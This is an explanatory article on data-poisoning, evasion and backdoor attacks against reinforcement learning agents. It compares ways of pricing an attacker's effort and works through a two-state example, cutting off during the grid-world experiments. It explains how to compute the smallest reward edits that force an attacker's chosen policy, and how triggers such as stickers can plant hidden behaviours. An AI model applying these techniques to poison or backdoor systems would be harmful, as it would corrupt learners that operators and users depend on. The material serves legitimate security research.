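# The cost of data poisoning in reinforcement learning, compared with attacks on deployed policies

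## How a reinforcement learner is trained, deployed and attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers have used the method to play video games, steer robots and choose which news story a website shows a visitor. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state the agent may encounter.

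An adversary can attack the policy during training or after it. Data poisoning corrupts what the agent learns from, so that it learns a different policy. Evasion leaves the trained policy unchanged and manipulates what the agent observes or faces. Poisoning sometimes costs less than evasion, because altering a few records once could make an agent misbehave for as long as it runs. Whether it costs less depends on which data the attacker can reach, how the agent learns, and what counts as a cost.

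### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal in the usual way, as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

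Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use this version of the model as the basis for their survey of attacks, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. An attacker can alter the observation without changing the state.

To choose well, the agent needs to know what each action is worth in the long run. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

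$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here V(s′), the value of state s′, is the maximum of the Q-values of the actions available there. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. The margin is the gap between that Q-value and the second highest, and much of the cost of an attack depends on it.

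### A two-state example

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) test their attack in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* on a problem small enough to solve by hand. The problem has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1. "Move" takes it to the other state and gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the training data consist of four records, one for each state-action pair.

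| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Clean Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 10 |
| A | move | 0 | B | 9 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 10 |
| B | move | 0 | A | 9 |

An agent that stays forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the Q-value of staying. An agent that moves once and then stays forever gets nothing now and 10 from the next step on, so the Q-value of moving is 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting. Staying is therefore the best action in both states, by a margin of 1.

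The attacker wants the agent to learn the target policy, which is to choose "move" in every state. An agent that adopts this policy shuttles between A and B and earns 0 forever. The agent loses only 1 from a single wrong move, which is the margin, but all 10 from always following the target policy.

The learner in this example first estimates the rewards and transitions by averaging over the records, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment as though the estimates were exact. Each pairing has only one record, so its estimated reward is the reward in that record.

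### Fresh experience and stored records

Each row of the table, leaving out the Q-value, is a training record consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Most reinforcement learning methods train on such records but get them in different ways.

In online learning, the agent gathers its own data by repeatedly acting, receiving feedback and updating its policy. Many online learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample from. In offline learning (the older name is batch learning), the learner receives a fixed set of records collected by some other policy and has no contact with the environment until deployment. Levine and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that trial and error is expensive in robotics and dangerous in healthcare or driving. They add that even where an agent could experiment safely, a large existing log may be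 better to learn from for a complex task.

Real systems can learn both online and from a file. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes a news site that picks an article for each visitor and counts a click as a reward of 1. The site serves visitors all day and updates its policy at night. It learns online, since each night's policy affects the next day's data, but for a few hours each night it learns from a file. An attacker who gets into the site's backend during those hours can change the day's rewards before the update runs, and so control the policy the site follows the next morning.

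### Where an attacker can interfere

Attackers can tamper with more than stored rewards. The tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) lists every signal that an attacker might replace in a single round of interaction: the state the agent perceives, the action the environment receives, and the reward and next state the environment returns.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks on live feedback. A multi-armed bandit is a form of reinforcement learning in which the state never changes. The learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. In the paper's set-up, an attacker sits between the world and the learner. The learner picks an arm, the world generates a reward, and the attacker subtracts a chosen amount before the learner receives it. This resembles large commercial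 systems, where separate modules choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy, so the reward has to travel between them.

The attacker may instead swap the executed action. The agent picks one action, the environment receives another, and the agent attributes the outcome to the action it picked. The method in *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* leaves the target action unchanged when the agent picks it and otherwise substitutes the worst available action, so that every alternative appears to give poor results. This works only if the target action is not itself the worst one. The method fails in the two-state problem because the target action, moving, is the worst. For an agent that will move at every later step, moving now is worth 0 and staying now is worth 1. Rewriting the stored rewards would succeed there, because the data contain every pairing of state and action and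 the rewards can be any size. Whether an attack is possible can therefore depend on which channel the attacker uses.

After training, the remaining targets are the agent's observations and its environment. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) added small perturbations to the screen images that trained Atari agents received, and scores fell sharply on all four games tested. In the simulated robot contests of *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker instead controls an opponent whose movements produce natural, unaltered observations that make the victim play badly. This opponent wins without becoming a strong player in general. Schott and colleagues also include attacks that disturb the environment's dynamics (its transition rule).

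Evasion is limited because false observations can only make a policy take actions that it already takes on some input. In the small example, the clean policy stays in both states, A and B, so an attacker gains nothing by reporting B while the agent is in A, even by doing so repeatedly. The Atari networks, however, read four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so an attacker can search a great many inputs for one that produces the wrong action.

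### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks during training as poisoning and attacks during deployment as evasion. According to Ma and colleagues, poisoning changes the agent's policy, π, whereas evasion leaves π unchanged and replaces the perceived state s with another state s′, so the agent takes the action π(s′) instead of π(s).

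Evasion therefore works only while the attacker is interfering, whereas the effects of poisoning can last after the interference ends. The assumption that they will last is safest when the learner has stopped learning. The bandit algorithm never stops learning. It occasionally tries other arms, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time, although this happens less often over time.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training that a trigger in the input sets off after deployment. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* describes the planted policy as one that acts normally in the states an agent ordinarily visits and harmfully in a few special ones, for example when a particular sticker appears in a driving scene. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.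 This makes them hard to place on either side of a cost comparison.

Much of the recent research concerns how attackers plant a backdoor during training. Earlier attackers altered observations and rewards while an episode was still running. In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker waits until the episode ends and uses all of it to choose what to alter. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an attacker who may not use conspicuously large rewards and compensates by also changing the actions in the agent's stored experience. In the TurtleBot3 robot experiments in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker controls only some of the inputs that the policy receives.

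Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learner, and a black-box attacker does not. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete dataset and knows the learning algorithm, which is close to the white-box extreme. Huang and colleagues tested their perturbations in both settings and found that the attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the policy, but still did significant harm in most games.

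### Reward shaping

Engineers sometimes change their own agents' rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, so changing a learner's rewards is not in itself an attack. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which changes are harmless. One can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Along any path these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains on another. They also proved that any other change, apart from simple rescaling, may make an inferior policy come out best unless one assumes more about the environment. Poisoning attacks use these other changes.

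Ma and colleagues applied reward shaping to the two-state problem, using the clean value of each state, 10, as its potential. This adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to the reward for every transition, so the reward is now 0 for staying and −1 for moving. The Q-values become 0 and −1, so the margin is still 1 and the agent still stays, but it learns faster. A learner that starts from zero and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation needs 44 sweeps on the clean data to bring the value of staying within one per cent of 10, whereas on the shaped data it reaches its final values in one sweep.

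All four rewards shifted by 1 here and no decision changed, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The effect depends on whether the change favours one action over another. Ma, Jun and colleagues call their news-site attack "adversarial reward shaping". The name fits the mechanism, though reward shaping is normally meant to help the learner.

### Origins of the question

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir's *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* described altering game frames during training to push a Pong-playing agent towards a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker could change pixels but not the score. The usual history places attacks on training later, starting with attacks on finished policies in 2017, followed by the poisoning of bandits in 2018 and of batch reinforcement learning in 2019. In February 2017, Huang and colleagues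 described their work as the first on adversarial examples at test time, though the review *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) gives that credit to Behzadan and Munir. Later in 2017, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* also considered when to attack, on the reasoning that an attacker who has to disturb fewer frames has an easier job.

The same four researchers wrote both bandit papers of 2018, and two of them, Yuzhe Ma and Xiaojin Zhu, also worked on the batch paper of 2019. In that paper, Ma and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet extended data poisoning from bandits to reinforcement learning. The claim is fair for stored datasets, but less so if the doctored Pong frames count as data poisoning. Researchers are still working on the basic question of when reward poisoning can succeed. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies it for linear Markov decision processes, a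 class of environments with a simple mathematical structure.

The 2019 paper also has its attacker minimize the attack cost, which is the total change to the rewards, while still producing the target policy. Huang and colleagues had instead given their attacker a budget, an upper limit on how far the pixels could change. The two measures can't be compared directly because rewards and pixels have no common unit.

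## What counts as the attacker's cost

Even for attacks that change only rewards, researchers measure cost in several ways, and the same attacks can rank in opposite orders under different measures. Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The attacker then minimizes that number.

### Measuring changes to a stored dataset

Suppose a dataset has n records and the attacker changes their rewards by δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, many of which may be zero. The usual measures are:

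- L0, the number of records changed
- L1, the total change, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2, the Euclidean size, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞, the largest single change

L0 fits an attacker who has to work for each record separately, for instance by taking over one user account per falsified click. L1 fits an attacker who pays in proportion to the total change in the rewards. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a malicious seller who promotes a product by posting fake purchases. L∞ matters when the database has a validity check that rejects any reward too far from its expected value.

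L2 is harder to match to a real burden on the attacker. Under L2, one change of 2 has the same cost as four changes of 1, so concentrated changes are penalized more than spread-out ones. This loosely matches a monitor that overlooks small deviations and notices large ones, but L2 is probably popular more because it is mathematically convenient.

Ma and colleagues' attack is a convex optimization problem when the change to the data is measured by L1, L2 or L∞, so a standard solver can find the smallest change that succeeds. That guarantee doesn't cover L0, which counts the changed records and is not strictly a norm. Minimizing that count is generally a harder, combinatorial search.

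### Three prices for the same policy

In the two-state problem, the attacker wants the agent to move in both states. Three different changes to the rewards each give "move" a margin of at least 1. The swap exchanges the rewards for staying and moving, the penalty lowers both rewards for staying to −1, and the bonus raises only the reward for moving out of A.

| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
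|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Bonus | 1 | 4.22 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

We can confirm that all three work by comparing Q-values. After the swap, always moving earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 10, while staying once and then always moving returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. After the penalty, always moving returns 0, and staying once first returns −1.

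The bonus takes a little more arithmetic. An agent that always moves now collects 4.22 on every second step, so its value in A is 4.22/(1 − 0.81) = 22.22. In B it has to wait one step for the bonus, and its value is 0.9 × 22.22 = 20. Staying once is worth 1 + 0.9 × 22.22 = 21 in A and 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 in B. The margins are therefore 1.22 and 1. (The exact reward is 38/9, or 4.222…; at 4.22 the margin in B is 0.999.)

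Which attack has the lowest cost depends on how cost is measured. The bonus involves the fewest records but has the highest cost by every other measure. The swap involves the most records but has the lowest cost by every other measure, tying with the penalty on total change.

No other poisoning of these four records does better. For L0, the minimum is one changed record. For the other measures, the minimum follows from the sum of the margins of "move" in A and B. The future values cancel in this sum, leaving the two rewards for moving minus the two rewards for staying. The result is −2 on the clean data and must be at least 2 after the attack, because each margin must be at least 1. The attacker therefore has to shift the rewards by at least 4 in total. Spreading that shift evenly over the four records, as the swap does, gives the lowest possible L2 and L∞. Ma and colleagues' solver also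 returned the swap when they ran it with L2.

Half of that total is needed only for the margin. An attacker satisfied with the slightest preference for moving would need a total change of just over 2. Ma and colleagues require a margin because without one there is no smallest successful attack, since a slightly smaller change would always work too.

The range of allowed rewards also limits the attacker's options. On a news site that records a click as 1 and no click as 0, a stored reward of −1 or 4.22 would look obviously wrong. If all rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the sum in the argument above can reach 2 only when both rewards for moving are 1 and both rewards for staying are 0. The swap is then the only one of these attacks still possible, even if the attacker would strongly prefer to edit a single record.

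### Shares, caps and pooled budgets

Raw counts are hard to interpret for large datasets, so theorists often use the contamination rate, ε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a dataset of N records. The attacker inspects the clean data and may replace up to εN records with anything, including invented states and actions. The size of each change doesn't count toward ε.

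The attacker can use that freedom to change a single record by a large amount. Suppose the two-state dataset held 100 copies of each record, 400 in all. The learner averages the rewards for each state-action pair, so the attacker could produce the bonus by changing one record from 0 to 422. The contamination rate would be 0.25%, compared with 25% in the four-record dataset, but the total change would be a hundred times larger. The contamination rate is therefore a suitable measure of cost when an attacker controls a fixed share of the sources and nobody checks what they submit.

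Other models limit both how often the attacker interferes and how much. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count the corrupted training steps and separately record the largest change at any step. Their experiments also limit the total change within an episode. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) lets corrupted rewards reach the agent at a fraction ε of timesteps and adds a soft budget, which penalizes the attacker for exceeding a set amount of change.

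Two attackers with the same total budget for changing data may do quite different amounts of damage if only one can shift that budget between records. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two cases on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The learner scored 3,718 without poisoning. In one setting, an attacker with a fixed limit on each record reduced the score to 929, while an attacker who could shift a shared budget towards the most influential records reduced it to 681. The shared budget did more damage in five of the six settings.

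### Costs that accumulate during training

When the learner is still training, the attacker's cost grows each time the agent does something the attacker has to correct. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* defines the cost as total corruption, the sum of the absolute changes to the reward over every step of every episode. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) also use a cumulative measure for stored data in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, summing over all the episodes in the log.

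For live attacks, the usual question is how fast the total cost grows with the number of episodes, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the average cost per episode stays constant, but if it grows more slowly, the average shrinks towards zero. For example, a total that grows like the square root of T might be 100 over ten thousand episodes and only 1,000 over a million. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* calls an environment attackable only if the total can grow more slowly than T.

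This changes the ranking of the three poisonings. An attacker might apply them live over 1,000 steps, in which the agent moves 950 times and stays 50 times. The penalty alters a reward only when the agent stays, by 2 each time, for a total cost of 100. The swap alters every reward by 1 and costs 1,000. The bonus applies whenever the agent moves out of A, roughly every second move, and costs about 2,000. On the stored data, the penalty was never the only attack with the lowest cost, but here its cost is by far the lowest, and the gap widens as the agent stays less often.

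*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) allows the attacker to interfere only when the agent departs from the target policy. A successful attack makes the agent follow that policy most of the time, so any attack cost incurred while the agent follows it would keep growing without limit. The penalty for staying satisfies this rule but requires negative rewards. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker could lower the reward for staying only to 0, which would leave staying and moving tied.

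The cost of changing an agent's actions is measured in a different unit. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) count how many times the attacker replaces the agent's action with another one. To do this, the attacker has to see the state, read the agent's command and alter it before the environment responds. In a self-driving car, this might mean changing the braking force.

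Liu and Lai distinguish this cost from the loss, which they define as the number of steps on which the agent does not choose the target action. The two differ sharply in their exchange attack, where the attacker executes the target action whenever the agent picks the best action, and vice versa. In the two-state problem, an agent under this attack would soon learn to choose "move", since choosing it makes the agent stay and earn 1. The loss would be small, but the attacker would have to intervene at nearly every step, and the agent would still collect almost its full reward. Harm would begin only if the attacker stopped and the agent kept its new policy.

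The attacker's cost can also be measured in time. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) cap the change to any single reward at Δ, and changes within the cap add nothing to the cost. The cost is the expected number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values do not yet favour the target policy. If that number is infinite, the attack is infeasible under the cap. Counting rounds makes sense for an attacker who can stay between the learner and the environment for only a limited time, or who gains nothing until the learner adopts the target policy. A higher cap can sometimes shorten the attack, so the attacker may be able to finish sooner by making larger changes to the rewards.

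### Putting a price on each change

All these measures treat a unit of change as equally expensive wherever the attacker makes it. Research on spam filters dropped that assumption long before anyone poisoned a reinforcement learner. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) follows earlier work by Lowd and Meek in giving the attacker an adversarial cost function:

$$A(x) = \sum_{d} c_d\,\lvert x_d - x_d^A \rvert$$

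Here x^A is the message the spammer would most like to send, x is an altered version, and c_d is the cost of changing feature d. Removing the web link that the spam promotes has a much higher cost than rewording a sentence. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest A(x) among messages that get past the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also allows a cost of zero for features the attacker does not care about and an infinite cost for features the attacker must keep.

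Raising a value can also cost a different amount from lowering it. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives each feature one weight for raising it and another for lowering it, and suggests that a weight could be a dollar amount. With separate weights for rewards, the swap and the penalty no longer cost the same. If raising a reward costs 3 per unit and lowering it costs 1, the swap costs 8, the penalty 4 and the bonus 12.67. If raising costs 1 and lowering costs 3, perhaps because faking purchases is easier than suppressing real ones, the swap still costs 8, but the penalty costs 12 and the bonus 4.22.

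Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) write in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that researchers largely abandoned such cost functions once they began to focus on adversarial images. With images, a small mathematical distance represents a change that people can't see. Distance makes little sense in fraud detection, where a fraudster can tell what it costs to switch a transaction from an Android phone to an iPhone, but nobody can tell whether that change is "small".

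Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost. Using estimated prices, they found that a successful attack on one fraud detector earned an average profit of $125. Under this approach, the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a system that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs.

### Costs outside the formulas

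A formula that assigns a cost to each altered record assumes that the attacker can already write to the file, so its biggest omission is the cost of getting access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. For 71.6% of them, outsiders had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. Outsiders could send inputs to the finished model in 39.5% of cases. The survey covers AI in general, so the figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but they suggest that outsiders can reach a deployed model more often than its training data.

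Training data that is closed to outsiders may still come from public sources, where someone could tamper with it before collection. Among respondents with closed training data, 10% drew more than three quarters of it from public sources, while nearly half used no public data. Grosse and colleagues also compared respondents' answers with an earlier review of poisoning research, in which 13 of 16 papers let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents took a share in that range from public sources. Most took either a large share or none, so a contamination rate of 20% may be convenient for proving a theorem but rare in practice.

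In a white-box model, the attacker already knows the environment and the learner. An attacker without this knowledge may have to corrupt training data to get it, and that corruption adds to the attacker's cost. Rakhsha and colleagues consider an attacker who faces a series of learners and knows neither the environment nor how the learners work. This attacker first replaces every reward with the result of a coin flip, which makes the first learners wander through the whole environment while the attacker watches. The attacker can work out which rewards to change only after this phase. A white-box attacker would skip the phase and the corruption it involves.

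In some settings, even observing a deployed model is difficult. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, points out that outsiders lack access to a deployed model's internals and that operators do not build these systems for outsiders to query. It suggests that simple blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it, are candidates for practical attacks.

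Papers rarely count computation as part of the attacker's cost either. Xu and colleagues note that some earlier attacks on reinforcement learners use at least as much computing power as the learner. One of these attacks also requires seeing a whole batch of training data before choosing what to alter, which is impossible against a learner that updates after every step. Their own attacker has too little memory to learn from past observations, so it must decide from the current state, action and reward.

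For attacks on deployed models, researchers usually count queries, meaning inputs the attacker submits to see how the model responds. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) shows that this count can be misleading. It examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. If the contest had counted working time, the ranking might have been different.

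Both teams relied on their own expertise, which the query count does not include. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three reported a cost in dollars, which covered expenses alone, and none measured human effort.

Most reinforcement learning models account for detection risk indirectly, by capping the size or number of changes on the assumption that smaller or rarer changes are harder to notice. Kireev and colleagues suggest instead reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from getting caught. If an attack would bring in $1,000 and has a 30% chance of failing because someone notices it, its expected gain is $700 before expenses. The 30% is hard to estimate because it depends on who is checking and what they check. An automatic range check would immediately find the bonus,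 which changes a single record. The swap changes every record but leaves only ordinary values, so to notice it, someone would have to know which action should earn more.

An attacker can add up some of these items in dollars, such as stolen credentials, rented computers and hours of work. Grosse and colleagues assume, as economists usually do, that attacks happen only when the benefit exceeds the cost. Published dollar figures exist for a few kinds of training data, notably text from the web, but the theory of reward poisoning contains almost none.

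### Comparing a changed record with a live intervention

An attacker who edits a stored dataset can read the whole file and calculate the result in advance, and does not need to be present afterwards. A live attacker has to act while the agent is running, and the agent's next actions depend on what the attacker has already done. A unit of cost designed for one setting may therefore not have a definite meaning in the other. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), for example, extends the contamination rate to online learning. The original definition does not specify what the attacker knows at each moment or whether the attacker or the learner acts first, so the paper had to add those details. It assumes a powerful attacker who knows the environment and the algorithm and sees all past interactions.

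Some papers combine different kinds of interference into one cost, which requires deciding how much each kind counts. Rangi and colleagues add the total change in rewards to the number of actions overridden, so one override counts as much as a reward change of 1, the largest change possible on a single step if rewards run from 0 to 1. If every reward were multiplied by 100, the agent's best policy would stay the same and each override would still count as 1, but the same tampering with rewards would count 100 times as much. This dependence on reward scale does little harm to their analysis, which concerns how fast the total grows during training, but it would matter a great deal to anyone asking which attack has the lower cost.

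Rakhsha and colleagues count each change in reward toward the attacker's cost and add λ for each step on which the learner departs from the target policy. Whoever uses the model chooses λ, which sets how much a departure counts relative to a change in reward. In the two-state problem, a learner left alone stays at nearly every step, so doing nothing has a cost of about λ per step. In the live example above, the changes to rewards cost 1 per step for the swap attack and 0.1 for the penalty attack, and both attacks add λ for the one step in twenty on which the agent stays. If λ is 0.5, the penalty attack has a lower cost than doing nothing, and the swap attack has a higher one. If λ is 0.05, doing nothing has a lower cost than either attack.

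Comparing the cost of editing stored training data with the cost of interfering with a deployed policy requires further assumptions about what each kind of access costs, how long the policy will run, how often the attacker would have to intervene, and how likely each intervention is to be noticed. These depend on the attacker as well as the system. For example, poisoning may be easier for an employee who can write to a robot's training database but never goes near the robot, while interfering with the deployed policy may be easier for a passer-by who can put a sticker in front of the robot's camera.

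## The cost of altering a fixed dataset

Ma and colleagues showed how to calculate the smallest change to a stored dataset's rewards that makes a learner adopt the attacker's target policy. The answer is exact for small problems, which makes it a good starting point for estimating how much an attacker must change in this type of attack.

### The learner and the attacker's problem

As in the two-state example, the learner averages the records and plans as if its estimates were exact, which is called certainty equivalence. For each state-action pair, it estimates the probability of each next state as the fraction of that pair's records that end there.

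The attacker may change any stored reward to any number, but leaves the recorded states and actions alone. The task is to find new rewards r as close as possible to the original rewards r⁰, such that the target policy π† wins in every state by a required margin m:

$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_p \quad\text{subject to}$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+m\quad\text{for every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)$$

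The Q-values must satisfy the Bellman optimality equation for the environment that the learner estimates. Cost is measured with the Lp norm, where p is 1, 2 or ∞.

The problem is convex, which here means that blending any two successful attacks gives another successful attack, at a cost no higher than the same blend of their costs. In the two-state problem, for example, averaging the swap and the penalty gives rewards of 0.5 for moving and −0.5 for staying, and moving still beats staying by exactly 1. Because of convexity, a solver can't get stuck on an attack that is only locally the best. The Bellman optimality equation would normally break convexity, because it contains a maximum over the next actions and the best action isn't known in advance. Here the target action must be the best in every state, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's Q-value. The transition estimates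 don't depend on the rewards, so they are constants, and the conditions on the rewards are linear.

A solution always exists if the rewards can take any size and every state-action pair appears in the data at least once. The proof uses the Bellman equation to recover rewards from a table of Q-values, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each entry. The attacker can choose a table with m for each target action and 0 for everything else, which gives rewards of (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for the others. In the two-state problem with m = 1, the rewards are 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. This attack succeeds, but its L2 cost is 2.69, compared with 2 for the swap. The construction proves that an attack exists, but the solver is still needed to find the one with the lowest cost.

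Both conditions matter. If a pair never appears in the dataset, the attacker has no reward to edit and the learner has no estimate for it. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the swap is the most extreme attack possible on the two-state data, so the attacker cannot achieve a margin above 1 in both states.

An attacker may also be unable to teach a target policy to a learner that doesn't keep a separate average for each state-action pair. Suppose an agent chooses a dial setting of 0, 1 or 2 and the learner fits a straight line to the rewards. No set of rewards will make it strictly prefer 1, because a sloping line is always highest at one end. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a general test for this limitation in environments with linear rewards and transitions. The test uses a convex program to find the largest margin that an attacker can give the target policy without changing the rewards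 for target actions. If that margin isn't positive, no low-cost attack exists. The test is for live training, but the straight-line learner would have the same limitation with a fixed dataset.

### Lower and upper bounds

Ma and colleagues also bounded the cost of the best attack. Their bounds depend mainly on the shortfall Δ. In each state, take the clean Q-value of the best alternative, subtract that of the target action, and add the margin m. The largest result over all states is Δ, or 0 if every result is negative. With T records in total, and N_min records for the rarest state-action pair, the bounds are:

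$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,N_{\min}^{1/p}\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/p}$$

The factor ½ appears because the attacker can close the gap from both sides, raising the target action's Q-value by Δ/2 and lowering the others by Δ/2.

The factor 1 + γ converts a change in Q-values into a change in rewards. A reward equals a Q-value minus γ times the value of the next state. If the Q-value and the next state's value each change by at most Δ/2, the reward changes by at most (1 + γ)Δ/2. In the worst case, the attacker has to change the rewards in all T records by that much, which gives the factor T^{1/p}.

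The lower bound contains the factor 1 − γ because the agent may collect an altered reward repeatedly. A change of x at every step adds up to x/(1 − γ), so a small change in rewards can have a large effect on Q-values. Even so, at least one pair's average reward has to shift by (1 − γ)Δ/2. To shift it, the attacker must alter that pair's records, of which there are at least N_min.

In the two-state problem, Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The lower L2 bound is ½ × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.1, the upper bound is ½ × 1.9 × 2 × √4 = 3.8, and the true minimum is 2.

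The upper bound is too high here because it allows for changes in future values that never happen. If the Q-value of moving rises from 9 to 10 and that of staying falls from 10 to 9, the best value in each state is still 10. Changing every reward by 1, instead of 1.9, is therefore enough to produce the swap.

The lower bound is far too low because it assumes that repeated rewards only help the attacker. Raising both rewards for moving by x raises the Q-value of moving by 10x, but the margin over staying improves by only x. The Q-value of staying rises too, by 9x, because an agent that stays once can still move at every later step.

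The two bounds differ by a factor of 38 in this example and would differ by a factor of 398 at a discount factor of 0.99, so they are a poor guide to the exact cost when the learner looks far ahead. They are more useful for comparing targets, since both are proportional to Δ, which anyone with the clean data can compute without solving the attack problem. An attacker could use Δ to choose a target policy within its means, and a defender could use it to see which harmful policies the learner is already closest to choosing.

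### How the cost grows with the dataset

Now suppose the two-state dataset contains n copies of each record, so T = 4n. Ma and colleagues proved that at least one minimum-cost attack shifts all the rewards for the same state-action pair by the same amount. Here that attack is again the swap, which changes the reward in every record by 1.

| Copies of each record | Records (T) | L1 cost | L2 cost | L∞ cost |
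|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 200 | 1 |

The L1 cost grows in proportion to T, the L2 cost grows in proportion to √T, and the L∞ cost stays constant. The upper bound scales the same way under each measure. A larger dataset therefore hinders an attacker who must limit the total amount of change, but not one who can rewrite the whole file at once and only has to keep each change below a detection threshold. Since all the rewards for a pair shift together, their spread around the average doesn't change, so a search for outliers within each pair would find nothing new.

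More data doesn't always raise the cost. The lower bound depends on the count of the rarest pair, so a dataset can grow enormously and still be vulnerable at a rarely recorded action.

None of these figures depends on how long the agent runs after training. In the two-state problem, the poisoned agent loses 1 at every step, or a million over a million steps, without the attacker doing anything further. But the attack lasts only as long as the policy does, so if the operator retrains on a clean copy of the data, the attacker has to start again.

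### Two grid worlds and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on three larger simulated problems. In the first, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. Entering most cells gives a reward of −1, but a few give −10, and the best policy is to take a long detour around them. The attacker wants the agent to take the short route through two of the −10 cells. The second grid has two goals, with rewards of 1 and 2, and every step gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to go to the nearer goal, and the attacker wants the agent to go to the farther one. Both datasets contain one record for each state-action pair.

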